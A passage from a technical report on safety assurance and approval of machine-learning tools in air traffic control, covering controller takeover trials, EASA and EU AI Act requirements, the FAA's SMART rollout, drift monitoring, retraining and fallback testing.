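The evidence supports relying on controllers when a failure is obvious, they have minutes to act, and flow managers can reduce the traffic. All three were true during the UK flight-planning failure of 2023. The evidence gives much less support for making controllers the main protection against silent errors, or against any failure that must be resolved within about a minute.

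### EASA's objectives for errors and failures

In its *Concept Paper*, EASA says that as tools become more reliable and more common, users over-rely on them without fully understanding their limits, which makes errors more likely when a tool fails. EASA considers how AI may affect five kinds of human error. In an *error of commission*, the user acts on a wrong output without questioning it, for example by following a marker that is too short. In an *error of omission*, the user leaves a task undone because the system seems to be doing it. *Slips* are inappropriate actions, such as approving the wrong item, and they matter more when users have to confirm more of what the system does. Users who rely heavily on AI may also have *lapses*, in which they forget to look at relevant information, or make *mistakes*, such as misapplying a solution the system generated. EASA expects errors of commission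 to become more likely as systems move from Level 1B to 2A to 2B.

Its objectives apply to the design, and a trial can check whether each one works in practice.

| Objective | What the designer should provide | What a trial could check |
|---|---|---|
| HF-26 | A design that makes user errors less likely | Do controllers misread the display in heavy traffic? |
| HF-27 | Teamwork between user and system, including a clear division of tasks | Can controllers name the tasks that the software is doing? |
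| HF-28 to HF-30 | Tolerance of user errors, ways to detect them, and prompt notice | Does the software flag a wrongly entered runway? |
| HF-31 | A diagnosis of the failure and the relevant information | Do controllers know which markers are invalid? |
| HF-32 and HF-33 | A proposed solution and help in carrying it out | Can controllers switch to fixed distances in time? |
| HF-34 | Notice that the system keeps logs of failures | Do the logs contain every failure that the testers caused? |

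For HF-31, EASA suggests visual or sound alerts and an explanation of how the failure affects the results. For HF-32, it suggests clear instructions for using a backup and an estimate of when the tool will return. A supervisor can use that estimate to decide whether to reduce traffic for ten minutes or for the rest of the day.

EASA also wants users to have more than one way to interact with a system, because noise or simultaneous messages can make speech unreliable. A tool that takes spoken commands therefore needs a screen or keyboard as well. Combined with HF-31, this also means the software should alert the controller when speech recognition has degraded and indicate the alternative. Otherwise the controller may lose half a minute repeating a command.

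HF-31 does not address silent errors, because a system can only report a failure that it has detected. EASA also describes the AI-based system as resolving the failure itself once the user agrees, which a crashed component cannot do. The alert and the instructions should therefore come from separate software. None of the objectives from HF-26 to HF-34 specifies how quickly controllers must notice a failure or how many of them must succeed, so the provider has to set those figures before a trial.

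### A trial for the arrival-spacing tool

In the earlier headwind example, the runway could take 30 landings an hour with fixed distances and almost 35 with the spacing tool. A trial of takeover should use the higher figure, because that is the traffic controllers will have when the tool fails. Five conditions would separate the main effects:

| Tool | Arrivals an hour | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | Shows how controllers perform today |
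| Working | 35 | Shows the benefit of the tool |
| None from the start | 35 | Shows whether the traffic is manageable unaided |
| All markers disappear during the run | 35 | Tests an obvious failure |
| Markers are too short for one aircraft type | 35 | Tests a subtle failure |

The difference in performance between the third and fourth conditions shows how much surprise impairs controllers. If they cope in the third but not in the fourth, a better alert may help. If they cannot cope in the third either, the provider has to reduce the traffic or find another fallback.

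For the subtle failure, testers could use the case in which a wrong prediction moves the marker from 3.45 miles to 2.72. Few controllers may notice, because distances normally vary with the wind. If so, the test would show that software has to catch this kind of error, and the controllers would not be at fault.

The failures must be unannounced. Controllers should first complete several ordinary sessions to get used to the tool. The failure should then come at an unpredictable moment, in some runs during bad weather. Only the first failure is a real surprise, because controllers will watch for another after that. Half the controllers should therefore experience the obvious failure first, and the other half the subtle one.

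The number of controllers available limits what these tests can show. If 20 controllers meet the same kind of failure for the first time and all notice it in time, the result shows with 95% confidence only that at least 86% of controllers would do so. If one of the 20 misses it, the figure falls to 78%. As with injected faults, demonstrating 95% takes 59 trials without a miss. Each trial needs a different controller, and one approach unit may not employ that many. Several airports with the same tool could pool their results if their traffic and procedures are similar enough.

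Testers should record at least these measures:

- **Detection.** They count the controllers who never notice, and time the others from the moment of the failure. An average of 25 seconds among 18 controllers is misleading if two more never noticed.
- **Separation.** They count losses of separation and record the smallest distance between each pair. If losses occur in 2% of runs, 20 runs have a 67% chance of showing none, so the distances provide more information than the count.
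- **Workload.** Controllers rate it every few minutes during the run, because a rating at the end can hide a short peak.
- **Recovery.** Testers continue until the traffic is back to a manageable level, and note how many aircraft had to wait or abandon their approach.
- **Misplaced distrust.** They also count how often controllers ignore a marker that is correct.

A trial before the tool enters service cannot measure loss of skill, because every participant still spaces aircraft without it each working day. After a year of use, the provider should have the same controllers repeat the condition with 30 arrivals and no tool. If they have become slower or leave larger gaps, they need regular practice without the tool. Switching it off in quiet hours would provide some practice, but only in easy traffic. Practising for a failure at 35 arrivals an hour requires a simulator.

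## Getting the tool approved and keeping the approval valid

In Europe, the main approval concerns a change to a working air traffic service, of which the machine-learning model is only one part. For the arrival-spacing tool, three organisations each have to show something different: EUROCONTROL, which trains the models; a manufacturer, which builds them into the controllers' display; and an air navigation service provider, which puts the display into service.

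### Who has to show what in Europe

The *developer* knows how the models behave and has evidence on the training data, the test results, the operational design domain and the traffic on which the models perform badly. European rules have no separate approval for an organisation that only trains models, so the manufacturer or the provider normally has to secure this evidence by contract. Otherwise the provider may be unable to assess the tool after its next update.

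The *equipment integrator*, usually a manufacturer, falls under two regulations from 2023. Regulation 2023/1769 covers EASA's approval of organisations that design or produce air traffic equipment. Regulation 2023/1768 sets out three ways to show that the equipment complies:

- EASA certifies equipment that controllers use to talk to pilots, separate aircraft or prevent collisions.
- An approved manufacturer declares that its communication, navigation or surveillance equipment complies.
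- For most other equipment, a statement of compliance is enough, and the provider can issue it.

The spacing tool helps separate aircraft, so it would probably need a certificate. The climb-rate predictor supports flow management and would probably need only a statement of compliance.

The provider is responsible for the service under Regulation 2017/373. It notifies its authority of the change and carries out a safety assessment or, if it is the Network Manager, a safety support assessment. In a safety assessment, the provider must argue that the safety criteria are valid and that the changed system will meet them and continue to meet them. It must also state what it will monitor to confirm this.

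The authority then decides whether to review the change. It weighs how severe the consequences could be and how likely the argument is to be complex or unfamiliar to the provider. A provider's first machine-learning tool is almost certain to be unfamiliar, so the authority will probably review it, and the provider must then wait for approval before using it. EASA is the authority for the Network Manager, and national authorities supervise most other providers.

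The provider still needs to do its own assessment when the equipment is certified. Suppose the manufacturer tested the spacing tool with a new wind measurement every ten seconds, but the airport's system supplies one every two minutes. The certificate is valid and the tool works as designed, but the markers lag behind changes in the wind. Only the provider can notice this, and only if the manufacturer has written down the ten-second assumption.

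### What the software standards cover

EUROCAE, which develops technical standards for European aviation, publishes the two standards that providers and manufacturers mainly use for ground software. ED-153 covers the safety of air navigation software and uses the four software assurance levels. ED-109A covers the integrity of software in communication, navigation, surveillance and air traffic management systems, and has six levels. Authorities accept both standards as evidence of rigorous development, although neither is law. The level numbers in the two standards don't correspond, so a contract that specifies "level 4" has to include the name of the standard.

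Both standards suit software in which engineers can trace each piece of code to a requirement, so they work well for Curtain, the runtime checks and the older calculation that takes over. ED-109A also has guidance on off-the-shelf software, which helps with a product such as TensorFlow. But engineers can't use either standard to assess the roughly 500,000 learned parameters in the climb-rate predictor, because no individual parameter corresponds to a requirement, so learning assurance has to cover them.

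This split makes resilience easier to verify, because the parts that detect a failure and replace the model are ordinary code, which engineers have decades of experience verifying. A provider with a limited budget can gain more certainty by spending it on verifying those parts than on further tests of the neural network.

A new standard, ED-324, should cover the learned part. EUROCAE is writing it with the American standards body SAE, which will publish it as ARP6983. It had been due in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the responsible working group's web page, still lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Reports with supporting information, use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning should follow by the end of June 2027, so the first users of the standard may have to apply it without worked examples.

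### The AI Act and EASA's proposal

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", whether these arise within the system or in its environment. Developers may achieve robustness through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". The article also requires protection against poisoned training data and inputs crafted to mislead the model, and requires developers to state the system's accuracy in its instructions.

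"As resilient as possible" gives testers no threshold, and the word "may" makes the backup optional. The Act also treats a backup as a way to achieve robustness, whereas in EASA's terms it provides resilience. An applicant should distinguish robustness from resilience, or a test with noisy inputs could end up as the only evidence for an untested fallback.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act does not apply directly to an air traffic tool. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law, Regulation 2018/1139, so that the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. These include rules for air traffic providers and their equipment. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the EU Council gave final approval in June to amendments to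 the Act.

The general standard that should explain how to measure accuracy and robustness under the Act, prEN 18229-2, was still being developed in December 2025, according to a guide by Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025).

EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 on 10 November 2025 (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the part of the Act that contains Article 15. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists technical robustness and safety risk mitigation among the elements the NPA addresses. It also reports EASA's comments that the requirements depend mainly on how much authority the AI system has, and also on its effect on safety. The spacing tool has little authority because a controller decides what to do with each marker, but a wrong marker could have serious effects.

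EASA's 2024 concept paper is the best guide to how this would work in practice. EASA slides from November 2025 show that it kept some of the paper's objectives unchanged and moved others, such as the one on over-reliance, which moved from ethics to human factors. In the concept paper, robustness is part of learning assurance, while resilience is covered mostly under what EASA calls safety risk mitigation. After the rest of the work is complete, the applicant judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable and adds another layer of protection if it is not.

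This approach also requires a backup only under certain conditions, so an applicant could argue that its model is good enough not to need one. An authority should be sceptical of that argument, because errors measured in testing are a poor guide to the remaining risk in service.

The proposal was not yet in force in late 2026. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments closed in March and that EASA had still not responded to them in September.

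| Document | What it would provide | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| NPA 2025-07 | General specifications for AI that assists or cooperates with people | Comments closed in March 2026; responses outstanding in September |
| Second NPA | Links from those specifications to the rules for each aviation domain | Planned for 2026; still to come in September |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | A standard for developing machine-learning systems | Draft; target date 31 December 2026 |

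The second proposal matters more to a provider, because the first has no effect on air traffic services until other rules refer to it. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* gives 2026 as the planned year for the second. EASA lists Regulations 2017/373, 2023/1768 and 2023/1769 among the rules concerned, along with those on controllers' licences. Changes to the licensing rules could affect how controllers train for a tool's failure.

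A provider that wants approval at the end of 2026 has to work with the existing rules on changes, the existing software standards and EASA's non-binding guidance. Before testing begins, it should agree with its authority on what evidence will be enough, because a later disagreement could mean repeating the tests.

### A model safety argument

The table sets out an argument for the arrival-spacing tool at one airport. The main claim is that arrivals will be as safe as before, both while the tool works and while it is failing.

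| Branch | Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional verification | The test data represent the airport's traffic | Counts by aircraft type, airline, runway and wind | Next year's traffic may differ |
| | Markers meet the time-gap targets wherever the learned models are in use | Coverage functions, then a final test on fresh data | Some combinations of airline and aircraft type have few test pairs |
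| | The installed tool gives the same markers as the tested models | The full test set, run through both | Live inputs may arrive late or in another format |
| | The surrounding code meets software assurance level 3 | Records required by ED-153 or ED-109A | The standards do not assess the learned parameters |
| Resilience | Software detects missing, late and impossible outputs | At least 59 different injected faults of each kind, all caught | Kinds of fault that nobody injected |
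| | A marker that is plausible but too short does not reach the controller | Injected errors, checked against a simple wind calculation | Both calculations use the same wind measurement |
| | Fixed distances remain available when the tool stops | Shutdown tests of each server, network link and display | Shared software that the tests did not stop |
| | Aircraft already on final approach stay safe during the switch | Simulated failures in strong headwinds | Combinations of wind and traffic outside the simulations |
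| | Controllers notice a failure and can handle 35 arrivals an hour | Unannounced failures in a simulator | With 20 controllers and no misses, the result supports only 86% |
| Both | The other claims stay true in service | Monitoring, reassessment and regular use of the fallback | Slow changes in groups with little traffic |

The two main branches need separate evidence because good results in one cannot make up for weak results in the other. If better training halves the number of short gaps, controllers are no more likely to notice when the markers freeze. Even a perfect switch to fixed distances does not help when a wrong marker passes every check.

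The branches are still connected, and one doubt can weaken both. Suppose the models produce a dangerously short marker for one pair in 10,000, the runtime check catches 95% of these, and the controller catches half of the rest. At an airport with 250,000 arrivals a year, the expected number that get through is

250,000 × 0.0001 × 0.05 × 0.5 ≈ 0.6 a year.

If a faulty wind measurement causes a fifth of the dangerous markers, the check misses all of those because it uses the same measurement. It then misses 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 24% of all dangerous markers instead of 5%, and the number that get through rises to three a year. Multiplying the success rates of separate safeguards is valid only if the argument also shows that they fail independently.

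The column of remaining doubts should never be empty. A stated doubt is more useful to an authority than a claim of certainty, because the authority can ask for a limit that addresses it. For example, if few controllers have taken part in the simulator trial, the provider could cap the runway at 32 arrivals an hour for the first six months. The cap reduces the tool's benefit but gives controllers more time to respond if the tool fails.

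### The United States and SMART

The FAA both runs and regulates US air traffic control, so an internal office oversees the safety of its traffic organisation. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance favours introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses. It also distinguishes *learned* AI, which stays fixed after training, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing in use and is much harder to assure.

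The FAA's largest current test of its approach is SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories). SMART is a planning tool, so its role is closer to the Network Manager's than to the arrival-spacing display's. *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026) describes its launch around Washington on 21 September 2026. The tool combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict congestion hours or days ahead.

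FAA specialists in Washington review SMART's output and send recommendations to the national command centre in Virginia, which passes them to the facilities concerned. Local managers then decide whether to act (Pope, 2026, *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*). Controllers remain responsible for separating aircraft.

An error in SMART is therefore unlikely to bring two aircraft together directly. SMART is more likely to underestimate the traffic in a sector, with the result that nobody reroutes any flights. The specialists' review offers little protection against this failure. They can reject a bad recommendation, but they may have no reason to look for one that SMART never made.

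The FAA extended SMART to all 22 of its en-route centres on 10 November. It reported that the tool had helped to reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. That is between three and four flights a day over 50 days. The averages cover only rerouted flights, and the announcement omitted how many recommendations the specialists rejected and how often the forecasts were wrong. The figures suggest a modest benefit but provide almost no evidence about safety.

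Little is public about how the tool was tested or what the fallback is if it fails. The FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* calls the tool a planning layer that works alongside existing systems. This suggests that traffic managers could carry on without it, but the fact sheet contains no test results and describes no fallback. In *FAA Expands On New ATC Software Deployment Details*, Broderick reported a plan to begin with high-level en-route airspace and expand as the FAA validated the process.

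The relationship between SMART and a second system, Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS), also needs explaining. The FAA's contract with Air Space Intelligence, worth $875 million over 12 years, covers both. FAA managers will use FMDS to estimate traffic and adjust schedules. BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026) describes SMART as an addition within FMDS, which is to become the command centre's main system. If the two share servers or data feeds, one fault could disable both SMART and the system that managers would fall back on. As with Curtain and its neural network, the remedy would be to separate the two or show by test that a failure in one leaves the other running.

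More than two dozen members of Congress asked for a pause in a letter of 9 October, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026). They objected that they had seen no safety evaluation and that, according to several sources, frontline staff had received a few days' notice of the launch or none. They also warned that overworked people tend to rely too much on automated advice. Several of their questions match the claims in a safety argument:

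- Did the FAA make a formal In-Service Decision, and did it complete a Safety Risk Management Document?
- How does SMART perform in severe weather, with degraded data or during an outage?
- Can staff override a recommendation after local managers have accepted it, and who records this?
- Which measures will decide whether the 90-day evaluation has succeeded?

The letter also cites a White House budget office memorandum, M-25-21, which classes AI in traffic control systems as high-impact. That status requires testing before use, an independently reviewed impact assessment and training for operators. The FAA might reply that SMART only advises planners, but the lawmakers ask for a written decision either way.

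Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy responded publicly on 13 October, calling SMART essentially "dumb AI" and emphasising that controllers would always control the airspace (Shepardson, 2026, *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*). That is a fair point about how severe a failure could be, but it does not answer the question about degraded data and outages, and a human decision-maker can still act on a wrong forecast.

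Private conversations may have gone further. *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reports that a talk with FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford eased some of Representative Don Beyer's worries, though Beyer signed the letter a week later.

The November expansion came on day 50 of what the lawmakers understood to be a 90-day evaluation before national use. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) notes that the FAA's announcement did not address their questions about testing and training. According to BigGo Finance, the controllers' union says the FAA did not consult it on design, testing or implementation, and House Democrats have asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review the rollout. The FAA may have tested the tool thoroughly, but outsiders cannot judge the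 tests until it publishes the results.

### Recording and drift alarms

Approval is based on evidence from past traffic, so the provider has to keep checking that the evidence still applies. For each prediction, it needs to record the inputs, the output, the model version, the result of each check, and whether the model or the fallback supplied the final value. It also needs to record the true value once known.

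An airport with several hundred arrivals a day can easily store every prediction. The Network Manager has far more, so it could keep every rejected prediction and a random 1% of the rest. It could keep a larger share for rare aircraft types, because a 1% sample would include very few of them.

A drift alarm compares recent errors with the level that the authority accepted. Suppose one aircraft type supplies 300 arrival pairs a month, and at most 1% may fall below the shortest reference gap. The provider expects up to three such pairs a month and sets the alarm to go off at eight. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the alarm goes off by chance in about 1.1% of months. If the rate rises to 3%, the alarm has a 68% chance of going off in the first month and a 90% chance within two. These figures hold only if the pairs are independent. A single day of bad wind data can affect many pairs at once and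 also trigger the alarm.

With 50 such groups, the provider would have to investigate roughly one false alarm every two months, which is manageable. A type with only 20 pairs a month needs a running total over a longer period, and a serious change could go unnoticed for most of a year. Using the conservative calculation from the start is safer for such types.

Changes in the inputs can give an earlier warning because the provider can detect them without waiting for the true value. For example, a revised approach procedure is usually published weeks before it takes effect. The provider can stop using the learned models for the affected traffic before the first flight under the new procedure, and resume after a new coverage test.

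The fallback rate is another useful signal and is easy to record. A rise can point to a new problem, as in the earlier example of a check on the climb-rate predictor. A fall should also trigger an alarm, because a drop to zero more likely means that an update has disabled the check than that the model has become perfect.

The provider should decide in advance how it will respond to each alarm. For example, it might stop using the tool for one aircraft type after a single alarm, and stop using it altogether after five alarms in a month. Without such a rule, staff have to argue for switching off a tool that the airport's schedule now depends on.

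### Retraining as a new change

A retrained model has different parameters and may make different errors, even if its name and interface stay the same. The provider should treat it as a new change to the functional system, notify the authority and repeat the parts of the assessment that depended on the old model. Regulation 2017/373 lets an authority approve a provider's procedures for managing changes, so the provider could run an agreed set of tests after each routine retraining. EASA's 2024 guidance is for models that stay fixed after approval and does not cover those that learn in operation.

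The coverage functions need recalculating too, because they describe where one model performs well. Fresh test data are essential. If engineers train 20 candidate models with error rates at the 1% limit, each has a 5% chance of passing with 299 pairs, and the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 64%.

New training data also partly reflect the spacing tool's own advice, because controllers adjust aircraft speeds to match its markers once it is in service. A model trained on these recordings could learn that aircraft fly as the tool predicted, when they did so only because controllers followed its markers. Article 15 of the AI Act requires developers to address such feedback loops in systems that keep learning after they enter the market, and periodic retraining can create the same loops. Engineers can check for them by comparing the new recordings with recordings from periods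 when the tool was off.

Before switching, the provider can run the new model alongside the old one for a few weeks without showing the new model's results to anyone. This reveals how the two models' results differ on live traffic, at no risk to the service. The old version should stay installed in case the new one has to be withdrawn.

Changes outside the model can require the same care. Suppose engineers install a new version of BADA with better climb rates for one aircraft type. The fallback improves, but the neural network was trained on the old BADA rates and may now overcorrect. The engineers should therefore rerun the network's tests before installing a BADA update, even one that looks like maintenance.

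### Exercising the fallback

A fallback can also break without anyone noticing. Suppose this happens once every five years on average, and only a full test reveals it. With one test a year, the fault goes undetected for six months on average, so the fallback is unavailable about 10% of the time. Roughly one in ten serious model failures would then happen while the fallback was broken. With monthly tests, the fallback is unavailable less than 1% of the time.

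Everyday use is only part of this test, because replacing occasional rejected predictions does not show that BADA can supply all the predictions. The Network Manager should therefore repeat the quiet-night switch to BADA for an hour each month, and move it to busier periods as confidence grows.
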